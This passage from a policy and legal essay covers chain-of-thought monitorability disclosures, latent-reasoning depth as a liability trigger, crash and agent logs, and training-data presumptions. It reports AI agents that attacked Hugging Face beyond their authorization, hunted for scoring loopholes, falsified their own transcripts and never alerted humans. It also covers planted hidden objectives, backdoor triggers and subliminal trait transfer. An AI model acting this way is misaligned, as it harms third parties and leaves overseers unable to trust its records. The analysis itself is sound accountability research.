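All else is rarely equal, since a developer is unlikely to consider a less readable architecture unless it has some other advantage. The Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. A company could therefore adopt a latent-reasoning model for its speed and still say it had followed the norms. But the brief makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem.

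Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further and recommends that companies regularly publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would cover internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily at that stage. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, if necessary without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

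Redwood also wants outside experts to review each company's evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is still monitorable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. In a later dispute, a claimant could compare what the company did with what it had said it would do.

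Davies and Guest (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concentrate on the written reasoning itself. They ask developers to give outside parties access to it and to disclose four indicators:

- Naturalness is how easily a person can read the reasoning.
- Faithfulness is how well the reasoning matches the computation the model performed.
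- Detection is how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system catches.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that at least one company had reported each of these, but none had reported them all.

In November, Davies and Bearman (2026) published an update under the same title that also requests access to details of the base architecture. They added this because a model can keep producing readable text while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere. By mid-October, all three companies had fully reported uplift and partly reported everything else. But they use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare, and outsiders can rarely reproduce them.

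To choose the indicators, the researchers scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether an outsider could verify the result. On that criterion, access to the reasoning received a 5 and training pressure on the chain of thought received a 1, even though they describe such pressure as the best-documented cause of reasoning that hides what a model is doing. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but they point to a serious gap. Neither depth nor the most practical disclosures would reveal whether a developer applied this pressure, which may be the training decision that matters most, and only the developer has records of it.

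### The monitorability tax

Whether companies will follow such norms voluntarily depends on what it costs them. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call this cost the monitorability tax and compare it with the benefit to society. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but each developer fears losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement may hold, because a company would gain little by breaking it. If the tax is larger, governments would need to legislate, and possibly reach an international agreement if developers could escape national rules by moving abroad. The report recommends that, whatever the size of the tax, governments start building the means to verify compliance.

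There are only partial estimates of what developers give up by making a model easier to monitor. OpenAI tested a family of models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation each time it runs and is slightly less capable. OpenAI trained each model only once, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

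Based on the savings Raschka cites, a developer that avoids looping would need about 8% to 22% more training computation to reach the same performance. Avoiding full latent reasoning could be a much larger disadvantage, but nobody knows because no company has confirmed using it in a frontier model.

OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it despite heavy criticism, which suggests that voluntary norms have limited influence. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. A legal presumption against opaque designs would add to that pressure by reducing the money developers save by using them.

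### Depth as a legal trigger

Depth can be measured reliably enough to separate ordinary transformers from models that reason at length in internal states. The deepest open model that reasons in text scores below 17,000 on Redwood's scale, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any secret model exceeded twice that. A large model that took a thousand latent steps would score in the millions. The choice of method changed the result for Gemma 3 1B by a factor of 2.3, so a threshold of, say, 100,000 would leave plenty of room for such differences.

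Such a threshold would probably not catch Astra, whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to OpenAI's chief scientist. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. A lower threshold might catch an increase that large, but it would also catch harmless quirks like DeepSeek's, and small differences in counting could decide the case. For changes this size, a court would learn more from tests of the finished model.

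When a model has high depth, it is reasonable to doubt that its written reasoning is a full account of what it did. A court could presume that the account is incomplete and let the developer rebut this with tests like those on DiffusionGemma. It should not presume more than that, because high depth does not suggest that the model misbehaved or caused an injury. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind definition, and Anca Dragan have suggested something similar outside the courtroom. According to Davies and Bearman, the two want developers who depart from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not suffered.

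There is a mathematical reason to give the developer the burden of proof on a model's depth. A developer can prove that a model is shallow by producing one shallow circuit that computes the same thing, whereas an injured person trying to prove that it is deep would have to rule out every shallower circuit, which is usually infeasible even with full knowledge of the architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also released software that calculates an upper bound on depth in seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its results were less than 30% above the bounds they had worked out by hand.

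## Missing records: Tesla's crash data and the logs of AI agents

A readable record helps after an accident only if somebody saved it and can find it. A lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash depended partly on one file that the company said it didn't have. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had more than a thousand transcripts to read.

### The missing file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

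On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that the car should have warned McGee and that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road the system was not designed for.

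The evidence they most wanted was a data package that Tesla calls a snapshot. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how a Tesla normally compiles a snapshot after a crash and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn it into a video that shows what the car detected and what it was planning to do. The family's expert in the drone example lacked this kind of intermediate record.

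Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car sent its snapshot immediately after the crash and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. The contents of a file marked this way usually remain until the computer overwrites them. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted.

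The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla says it searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. It says it found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of its contents instead, and within minutes found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla's server had received it. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

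The recovered video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles per hour. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. Because both sides relied on the data, an adverse inference that the missing file was simply bad for Tesla would have been too crude.

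The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. One of Tesla's own engineers had testified that someone at the company probably took "affirmative action to delete" the server's copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent. She refused both requests but ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. Tesla also held most of the evidence about what had happened to the file, which had given the plaintiffs a second problem of proof.

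Intent is probably easier to prove when a company has ignored explicit orders for a long time. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in another case, a Florida state judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two orders from 2023. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents in July 2025, days before the hearing.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides* found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) complained that Judge Bloom had ruled its handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. According to the motion, one of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, the jury punished Tesla for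 something Bloom had not found proven.

Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, filed briefs supporting the company in July. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

### Lost data and data that never existed

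Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what American federal courts may do about lost electronic data. It applies even when the underlying claim comes from state law, as in a case against Walmart over an accident with a yard truck before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A court can act under the rule only if all of these conditions hold:

- The party should have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
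- The party lost the data because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
- Nobody can restore the data or replace it from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court may then order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The harshest measures are a presumption that the data was unfavourable, an instruction that the jury may or must presume this, and a judgment against the party that lost the data. The court can impose these only if it finds "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation"; even gross negligence is not enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, carelessly lost data may have favoured either side, so a presumption against the careless party could distort the result more than the loss did.

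Bloom ruled under a different part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying court orders. Rule 37(e) would have been little use to the plaintiffs, because they had recovered the data. Rule 37(e) could have applied if the police had scrapped the computers and the server's copy had really been gone, but on Bloom's view of the evidence, the plaintiffs would probably have received only the milder measures.

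The rule would not have helped the plaintiffs if the car had never made a snapshot. *Schmidt v. Shifflett* (2019), a federal case about phone data missing after a truck collision, defines spoliation as destroying evidence, significantly altering it or failing to preserve it, all of which require that the evidence once existed. Tesla says that its car detected the SUV only through a "shadow mode", which gathers data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. So the most important evidence in the case existed because Tesla's engineers had a use for it. A rival that collected no such data would have faced less risk in court.

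A developer can also get much of the same protection by keeping data only briefly or restricting access to it. The duty to preserve evidence begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, and a log that is erased every hour may be gone by then. The hacker in *Benavides* says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, so he could not recover the file from a similar crash today. There are good security reasons to encrypt such data, but encryption may leave future plaintiffs entirely dependent on Tesla's own search.

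### What investigators could learn about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, could see from its own logs what the intruding agents did to its systems, but investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn why. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading those records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

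OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder. The agents' reasoning suggests a different main motive. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the motives, which often overlapped, and the investigators did not check the classification in detail.

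The transcripts also show that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

In a claim against OpenAI, the records of the company's own choices may matter more than the agents' motives. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and connected them to the same software store. A lawyer could ask whether a careful company would have made each of these decisions. Without the transcripts, the lawyer would find it much harder to connect any of them to the attack.

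Despite all this material, the investigators do not know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators' transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Part of the rest disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show something other than the command it ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

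Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. The investigators noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them on purpose.

They also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received a broader set of nearly 1,200 after pointing out gaps. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say the report discloses any other cuts that were important to their conclusions. Hugging Face could seek the same records in a lawsuit, but only because OpenAI had kept them. METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated. Investigations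 would then depend less on goodwill, but investigators would still need detailed records from before anyone noticed the incident.

### Logging by design

In 2019, the EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made the most direct proposal for filling this gap, which was to count missing logs against the producer. The group calls the underlying duty "logging by design". Logging is required only when it is proportionate, which depends on whether it is technically feasible, what it costs, whether the information is available elsewhere, how serious the risks are and how the log would affect other people's rights.

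In *Benavides*, the experts' presumption could have applied as soon as Tesla failed to produce the snapshot. The court might have presumed that the car detected the SUV early enough to warn McGee, and Tesla would have had to disprove it. Nobody would have needed to decide whether Tesla was deceitful or clumsy. Tesla would also have had a strong reason to search harder, especially since it said the file helped its defence.

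Even with the presumption, the plaintiffs would have had to answer Tesla's arguments that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash and that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

What a court should presume is less clear with AI agents. If the record of an agent's reasoning is missing, the court could presume that the agent knew it was exceeding its authority. But a company's fault usually depends on what its staff knew and did, so a log of when the company's monitoring raised an alarm and who responded may be more useful.

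The experts' presumption depends on the log being missing, whoever is to blame, so it would apply even if an agent had deleted the log. This is fair if the developer could have stored the log where the agent couldn't alter or delete it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack realised that the logs they could edit were not the authoritative copy, which suggests that separate storage protects logs.

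The Expert Group also considered businesses that use products they did not design. If a delivery company has to compensate a victim because its drone kept no log, it could recover the money from the manufacturer that chose to leave out the recorder.

### The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in certain products. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

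The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of other systems have more freedom, and could probably record a model's inputs and outputs but leave out the reasoning between them.

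Six months is short compared with how long lawsuits take. The family in *Benavides* sued almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs requested the data four years after it. Other rules might require a company that foresaw a lawsuit to keep the data longer, but if a victim's injury comes to light slowly, the provider could already have lawfully deleted the log. The two articles also contain no presumption in the victim's favour. A victim has to rely on other law for that, such as the presumptions of defect in the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

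Neither case would clearly fall under these duties even if it had happened in Europe. The Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-safety legislation, and it largely exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address part of this omission by proposing that developers disclose how they safeguard the models they use internally, including whether they log the models' interactions.

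The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days before the first deadline, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The Act generally applies to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, so the delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to keep a log.

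### Cost, privacy and logging for show

Text costs very little to store. If each of the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts contained five million tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Analysing them was far more expensive. The investigators used an estimated $400,000 of AI computation, which OpenAI provided for free. An injured person would have to pay for that analysis, so a right to the log may be of little use without financial help.

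Logging takes much more storage for a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of text. Suppose a model has 60 layers and produces 5,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token. Saving them all would take 600,000 bytes per token, or 150,000 times as much space as the text. A developer could instead save the model and its inputs and recompute the numbers when needed, but nobody can yet read such numbers reliably. Courts applying a proportionality test could therefore excuse the designs that are hardest to check, unless they also ask whether the developer could have chosen a more readable one.

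Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping records than storage is. A car's cameras record passers-by, and an AI agent's transcript may contain a customer's medical records or business secrets. Tesla's system limits the problem by sending a snapshot when there is a crash. This works less well for an AI system whose harm emerges slowly, such as one that unfairly rejects job applicants, because there is no single event to trigger a snapshot. The provider has to keep everything for a while or risk losing the evidence.

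Restricting access to a log is usually better than keeping no log. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries of sensitive information and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. Logs could be handled the same way, with courts deciding when a victim's expert may see them. Courts should be sceptical of a company that says it records nothing for privacy reasons but collects similar data to improve its products.

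A company may also comply with a logging duty without producing anything useful. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* complained that some of the data Tesla handed over was in an unsearchable, unusable format. A log can be one-sided, too. In its defence, Tesla relied on records of McGee's hands on the wheel, his foot on the accelerator and the warnings he received in the last 75 seconds. If the car had recorded only these, Tesla could have shown what the driver did wrong, but the plaintiffs could not have shown what the car had detected. A regulator could test for both problems before an accident by giving an outside expert the log of a staged failure and asking what went wrong.

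A log also offers little protection if nobody looks at it. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter mention an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers brought to light. Outsiders learned of the attack only later, whatever OpenAI had recorded.

For AI models, liability could also make the logs less reliable. If lawyers can use a model's chain of thought against its developer, the developer has a reason to train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Developers who have a duty to log reasoning should therefore also have to keep records of how they trained the model to write it.

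## Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

A frontier model learns from trillions of words, and developers rarely let outsiders see the whole collection. Anyone with an account can question the finished model, but several important safety claims are about its training data.

### Safety claims that depend on the data

A developer may say that it removed instructions for making biological weapons from the training data. If the model then gives a useless answer about a dangerous pathogen, it may never have learned the material, or the developer may have trained it to refuse to share what it learned. The difference matters if the weights leak, because a thief can often remove a refusal with a little extra training but has to find missing information elsewhere.

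A developer may also say that nobody planted a behaviour in the model, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Suppose the phrase is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 10²⁵ possible phrases, so a tester who tries a billion of them and finds nothing has learned very little.

Developers also say that they kept test questions out of the training data. A model that has seen the questions can recall the answers. A model that would otherwise score 60% scores 72% if 30% of the questions leaked and it gets all of those right. Leaks can distort safety tests in the same way, since a model may recognise a scenario and give the approved response. An outsider can write new questions, but a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder.

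A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts slightly with each batch of text, and they include no list of sources. A model that recites a long, rare document almost certainly learned from a copy of it, but a model can also learn from a document without being able to recite it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a fault that its researchers had planted in a language model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to please reward models, the AI models that score answers during reinforcement learning (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the quirks. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests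 that it had learned a general aim instead of 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams searched the model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams probed the model's odd behaviour, searched the data, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal numbers into patterns a person can often interpret. The data included the invented documents, which described the quirks in plain English.

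The result is good evidence that investigators need more than conversation with the model. It can't show how much the data contributed, because the losing team also lacked the weights. The search may have been easier than a real one, since the teams had been told to look for something wrong and the documents described it openly. The researchers also got the model to reveal the quirks without using the data, by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in secrecy did not apply.

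### Traits that a reader of the data would miss

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait and had it produce data unrelated to that trait. They then trained a second model, the student, on the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher with the instruction "You are obsessed with cats" that continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The numbers contain no reference to cats, but the student sometimes answers a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

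More dangerous traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher was a model that gave harmful advice, some students began to give it too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Other language models could not reliably detect the traits in the data. But the transfer mostly failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

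Suppose a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, and a small change Δ in those weights produces the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. One step of training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative. So, to a first approximation, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, though the movement may be too small to notice.

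Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning is large enough to matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Earlier researchers had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in small open models from Alibaba and Google. The 2026 paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

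If the effect depends on LoRA, an inspector needs to know the training method as well as the data. Otherwise, knowing which model generated the data becomes more important. In both cases, a developer could let inspectors read its entire dataset and still sell a model with a harmful trait that no one reading the data would have found.

### The French presumption of use

Copyright is where lawmakers have come closest to making undisclosed training data affect the burden of proof. A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her books faces the same problem as a safety tester, because only the company knows what data it used.

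Laure Darcos and other French senators introduced a bill in December 2025, and the Senate adopted it unanimously on 8 April 2026. Under the main provision of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work if an "indice", or indication, makes that use plausible. The indication may relate to the system's development, deployment or output, and the provider may prove that it did not use the work. The rule would also apply to lawsuits already under way.

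The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises parliament on bills, examined an earlier draft in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). It said that almost any fact could serve as an indication, including the system's answers, a technical report, a scientific article or a company's public statement, and that a single indication could be enough. Facts that come out in foreign lawsuits would count too. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, Maurel (2026) cites an American case which established that Anthropic had used millions of illegally downloaded books. A French novelist whose book was in one of the pirate libraries involved could cite that case.

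The court would presume only that the provider used the work, and would still have to decide whether that use was legal. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, and AI companies rely on this exception for training. Maurel expects the EU's Court of Justice to rule in early 2027 on a Hungarian case about whether the exception applies to chatbots.

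To rebut the presumption, the provider would present whatever evidence it has that it did not use the work, which would be little if it had kept no records. It could also ask for an expert examination, which the court would arrange in a way that protects trade secrets. The Conseil d'État expects the judge to weigh everything the parties produce, without the burden resting entirely on either side.

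Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that requiring a provider to prove it didn't use a work demands an impossible negative proof, because the provider can't show that the work is absent from among billions of parameters. But the provider would search its training data, not its parameters, and computers can search very large collections of text. The search is harder if the model learned from a translation or a long quotation, and impossible if the provider has deleted the data without keeping a record. In that case the provider caused the difficulty, though it may have had a legal reason to delete the data.

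Rudoni's argument about the trigger is stronger. He warns that resemblance alone between a work and an output could suffice, and that works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble each other. The Senate's text does not mention resemblance, but it allows an output to serve as an indication. Much would depend on how strictly judges read "plausible". Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, proposed requiring several serious indications that agree with one another. This would discourage speculative lawsuits, but it would also protect a provider whose model's outputs reveal little about its training data.

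Rudoni also asks why a presumption is necessary if a claimant can already request an expert examination. One answer is that an expert can't examine missing records, and without a presumption the claimant then loses.

Two amendments by another member of the National Assembly would have tied the presumption more closely to the provider's own conduct. *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers from the presumption if they met the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. *Amendement N° AC6* (Bothorel, 2026) would have applied the presumption only if, among other things, the provider had no documents showing it had excluded the work. But the claimant would also have had to show that the work resembled training data that was "declared or identifiable", and a provider could have prevented this by declaring nothing. The Assembly's culture committee rejected both amendments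 in June and adopted the Senate's text unchanged.

The bill has since stalled. The Assembly ran out of time to debate it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026), and it returned to the agenda for 19 November with 110 amendments. Industry groups warned that some models might leave France but named none (Boero, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, 2026). On 18 November the committee approved a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The far-right National Rally then proposed a series of changes to it, which Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow the bill down. Time ran out again, and there was no vote (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

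### Disclosure rules in Europe and California

The European Parliament prefers a different trigger. In March 2026 it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a presumption against providers that do not fully meet the resolution's transparency duties. The vote was 460 to 71, according to Lacourt (2026) in *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*. The presumption would cover training and the works a system looks up while answering. A provider that lost would pay the copyright owner's reasonable legal costs, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

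A novelist suing under the French bill needs some sign that the company used her book. Under the Parliament's proposal, the company's failure to disclose what it should have would be enough. This gives a company a clearer reason to open its records, since full disclosure would avoid the presumption. The presumption is also more likely to apply to a company that never used the book but made mistakes in its disclosures. The Parliament's resolution does not bind the European Commission, whose formal reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), begins by welcoming it.

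The EU already requires some disclosure. Article 53 of the AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation that covers where their data came from and how they selected it. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template. Under the Act, the summary should help copyright owners enforce their rights but be broad in scope instead of technically detailed. A novelist can learn from such a summary that a company copied large parts of the web, but probably not whether it copied her novel. The French senators introduced their bill because they thought this was not transparent enough.

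California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post high-level summaries of the datasets behind any generative AI system released since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information. Like Article 53, the law contains no presumption that would shift the burden of proof in a later lawsuit to a developer that publishes a vague summary.

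xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, objected even to this law and sued three days before it took effect. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, both in violation of the U.S. Constitution, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). To have the law suspended while the case continues, xAI had to show that the required disclosure was probably unlawful. A federal judge refused in March, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP, which supports the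 law, expected a decision later in 2026, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

### From copyright to safety

A copyright owner mainly needs to know whether a work was in the training data, because copying it can be unlawful in itself, whereas someone injured by an AI system usually needs to show what effect the data had.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to combine two medicines, and the combination poisons him. He suspects that the model learned the advice from an online forum. Under a rule like the French one, the court could presume that the developer trained the model on the forum. The man would still have to show that the forum led to the advice, and perhaps that a careful developer would have removed the forum's posts from the training data. The developer could reply that the model also learned from thousands of medical texts warning against the combination, or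 that the model invented the advice.

The presence of a text in the training data is weaker evidence here than in a copyright case. A large dataset contains plenty of bad advice that the model never repeats, and the subliminal learning experiments show that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. A presumption that the forum was in the data would therefore save the man only one step of his proof, and often not the hardest one.

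The copyright reasoning works better for claims about whether something was in the training data. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that it removed all detailed instructions for making a pathogen, or that its test questions were not in the data. If the developer kept no record to support such a claim, a court or regulator could presume that the claim is false. The developer could not then rely on the filtering as a safeguard, or on the test score as evidence of safety, but it would not automatically be liable for an injury.

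Presuming an effect would be a bigger step. The most direct way to disprove it is to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the results, which for a frontier model could cost nearly as much as the original training. A smaller model would be much cheaper to retrain but might behave differently. It seems fair to ask for such an experiment only when something specific connects the data to the injury. The man would have a good case for requesting one if the chatbot repeated a peculiar mistake that appears on the forum and almost nowhere else.

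### Trade secrets, personal data and dangerous material

Developers have real reasons not to publish their data. A competitor could save a lot of money by copying a carefully chosen mixture of sources. Text from the web contains names, addresses and medical details, and publishing it would spread them further. Publishing the documents that a developer removed as too dangerous would put them all in one place for someone planning an attack. Publishing test questions to show that they were left out of the training data could put them into the next model's training data.

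As with logs, restricted access would meet most of these concerns. The Conseil d'État's solution to the secrecy problem, an expert who works under a court's protection, would also suit most safety disputes. The expert could search the data on the developer's premises and report only whether it contained the forum, or whether the filter had missed any instructions for making the pathogen. The expert might also need a security clearance for the most dangerous material.

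An inspector can't read a whole training dataset. At 20,000 tokens an hour, 15 trillion tokens would take 750 million hours, or about 375,000 years of full-time work. The inspector has to rely on searches and needs some idea of what to search for, so confidential inspection is much better at checking a specific claim than at finding an unknown fault. The inspector also depends on the developer to hand over the data it actually used.

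### Signed records of training data

Outsiders would depend less on a developer's word if the developer signed a record of the data at the time of training. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The developer would compute a fingerprint for every document, sort the fingerprints, and repeatedly combine them in pairs until only one was left. It would sign this final fingerprint and deposit it with an outsider before any dispute arose. If the developer later showed an inspector an edited dataset, that dataset's final fingerprint would not match the deposited one.

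The developer could then prove that a document was in the dataset without revealing the others. With a billion documents, the proof takes about 30 fingerprints, or less than one kilobyte. To prove that an exact file was not there, the developer could show the two neighbouring fingerprints that the file's own fingerprint would have fallen between. This only partly answers the "impossible" negative proof, because a copy of the novel with one extra comma would have a different fingerprint, so an inspector would still need to search for near-copies.

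Signing the data takes little computation. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, and a computer that processes a gigabyte a second could fingerprint them in about 17 hours. Keeping the data itself raises a legal problem, because the EU's exception for text and data mining lets companies keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. The fingerprints are not copies of the works, so a developer could keep them after deleting the text. The novelist could then supply her own file for comparison, but the inspector could no longer search for near-copies.

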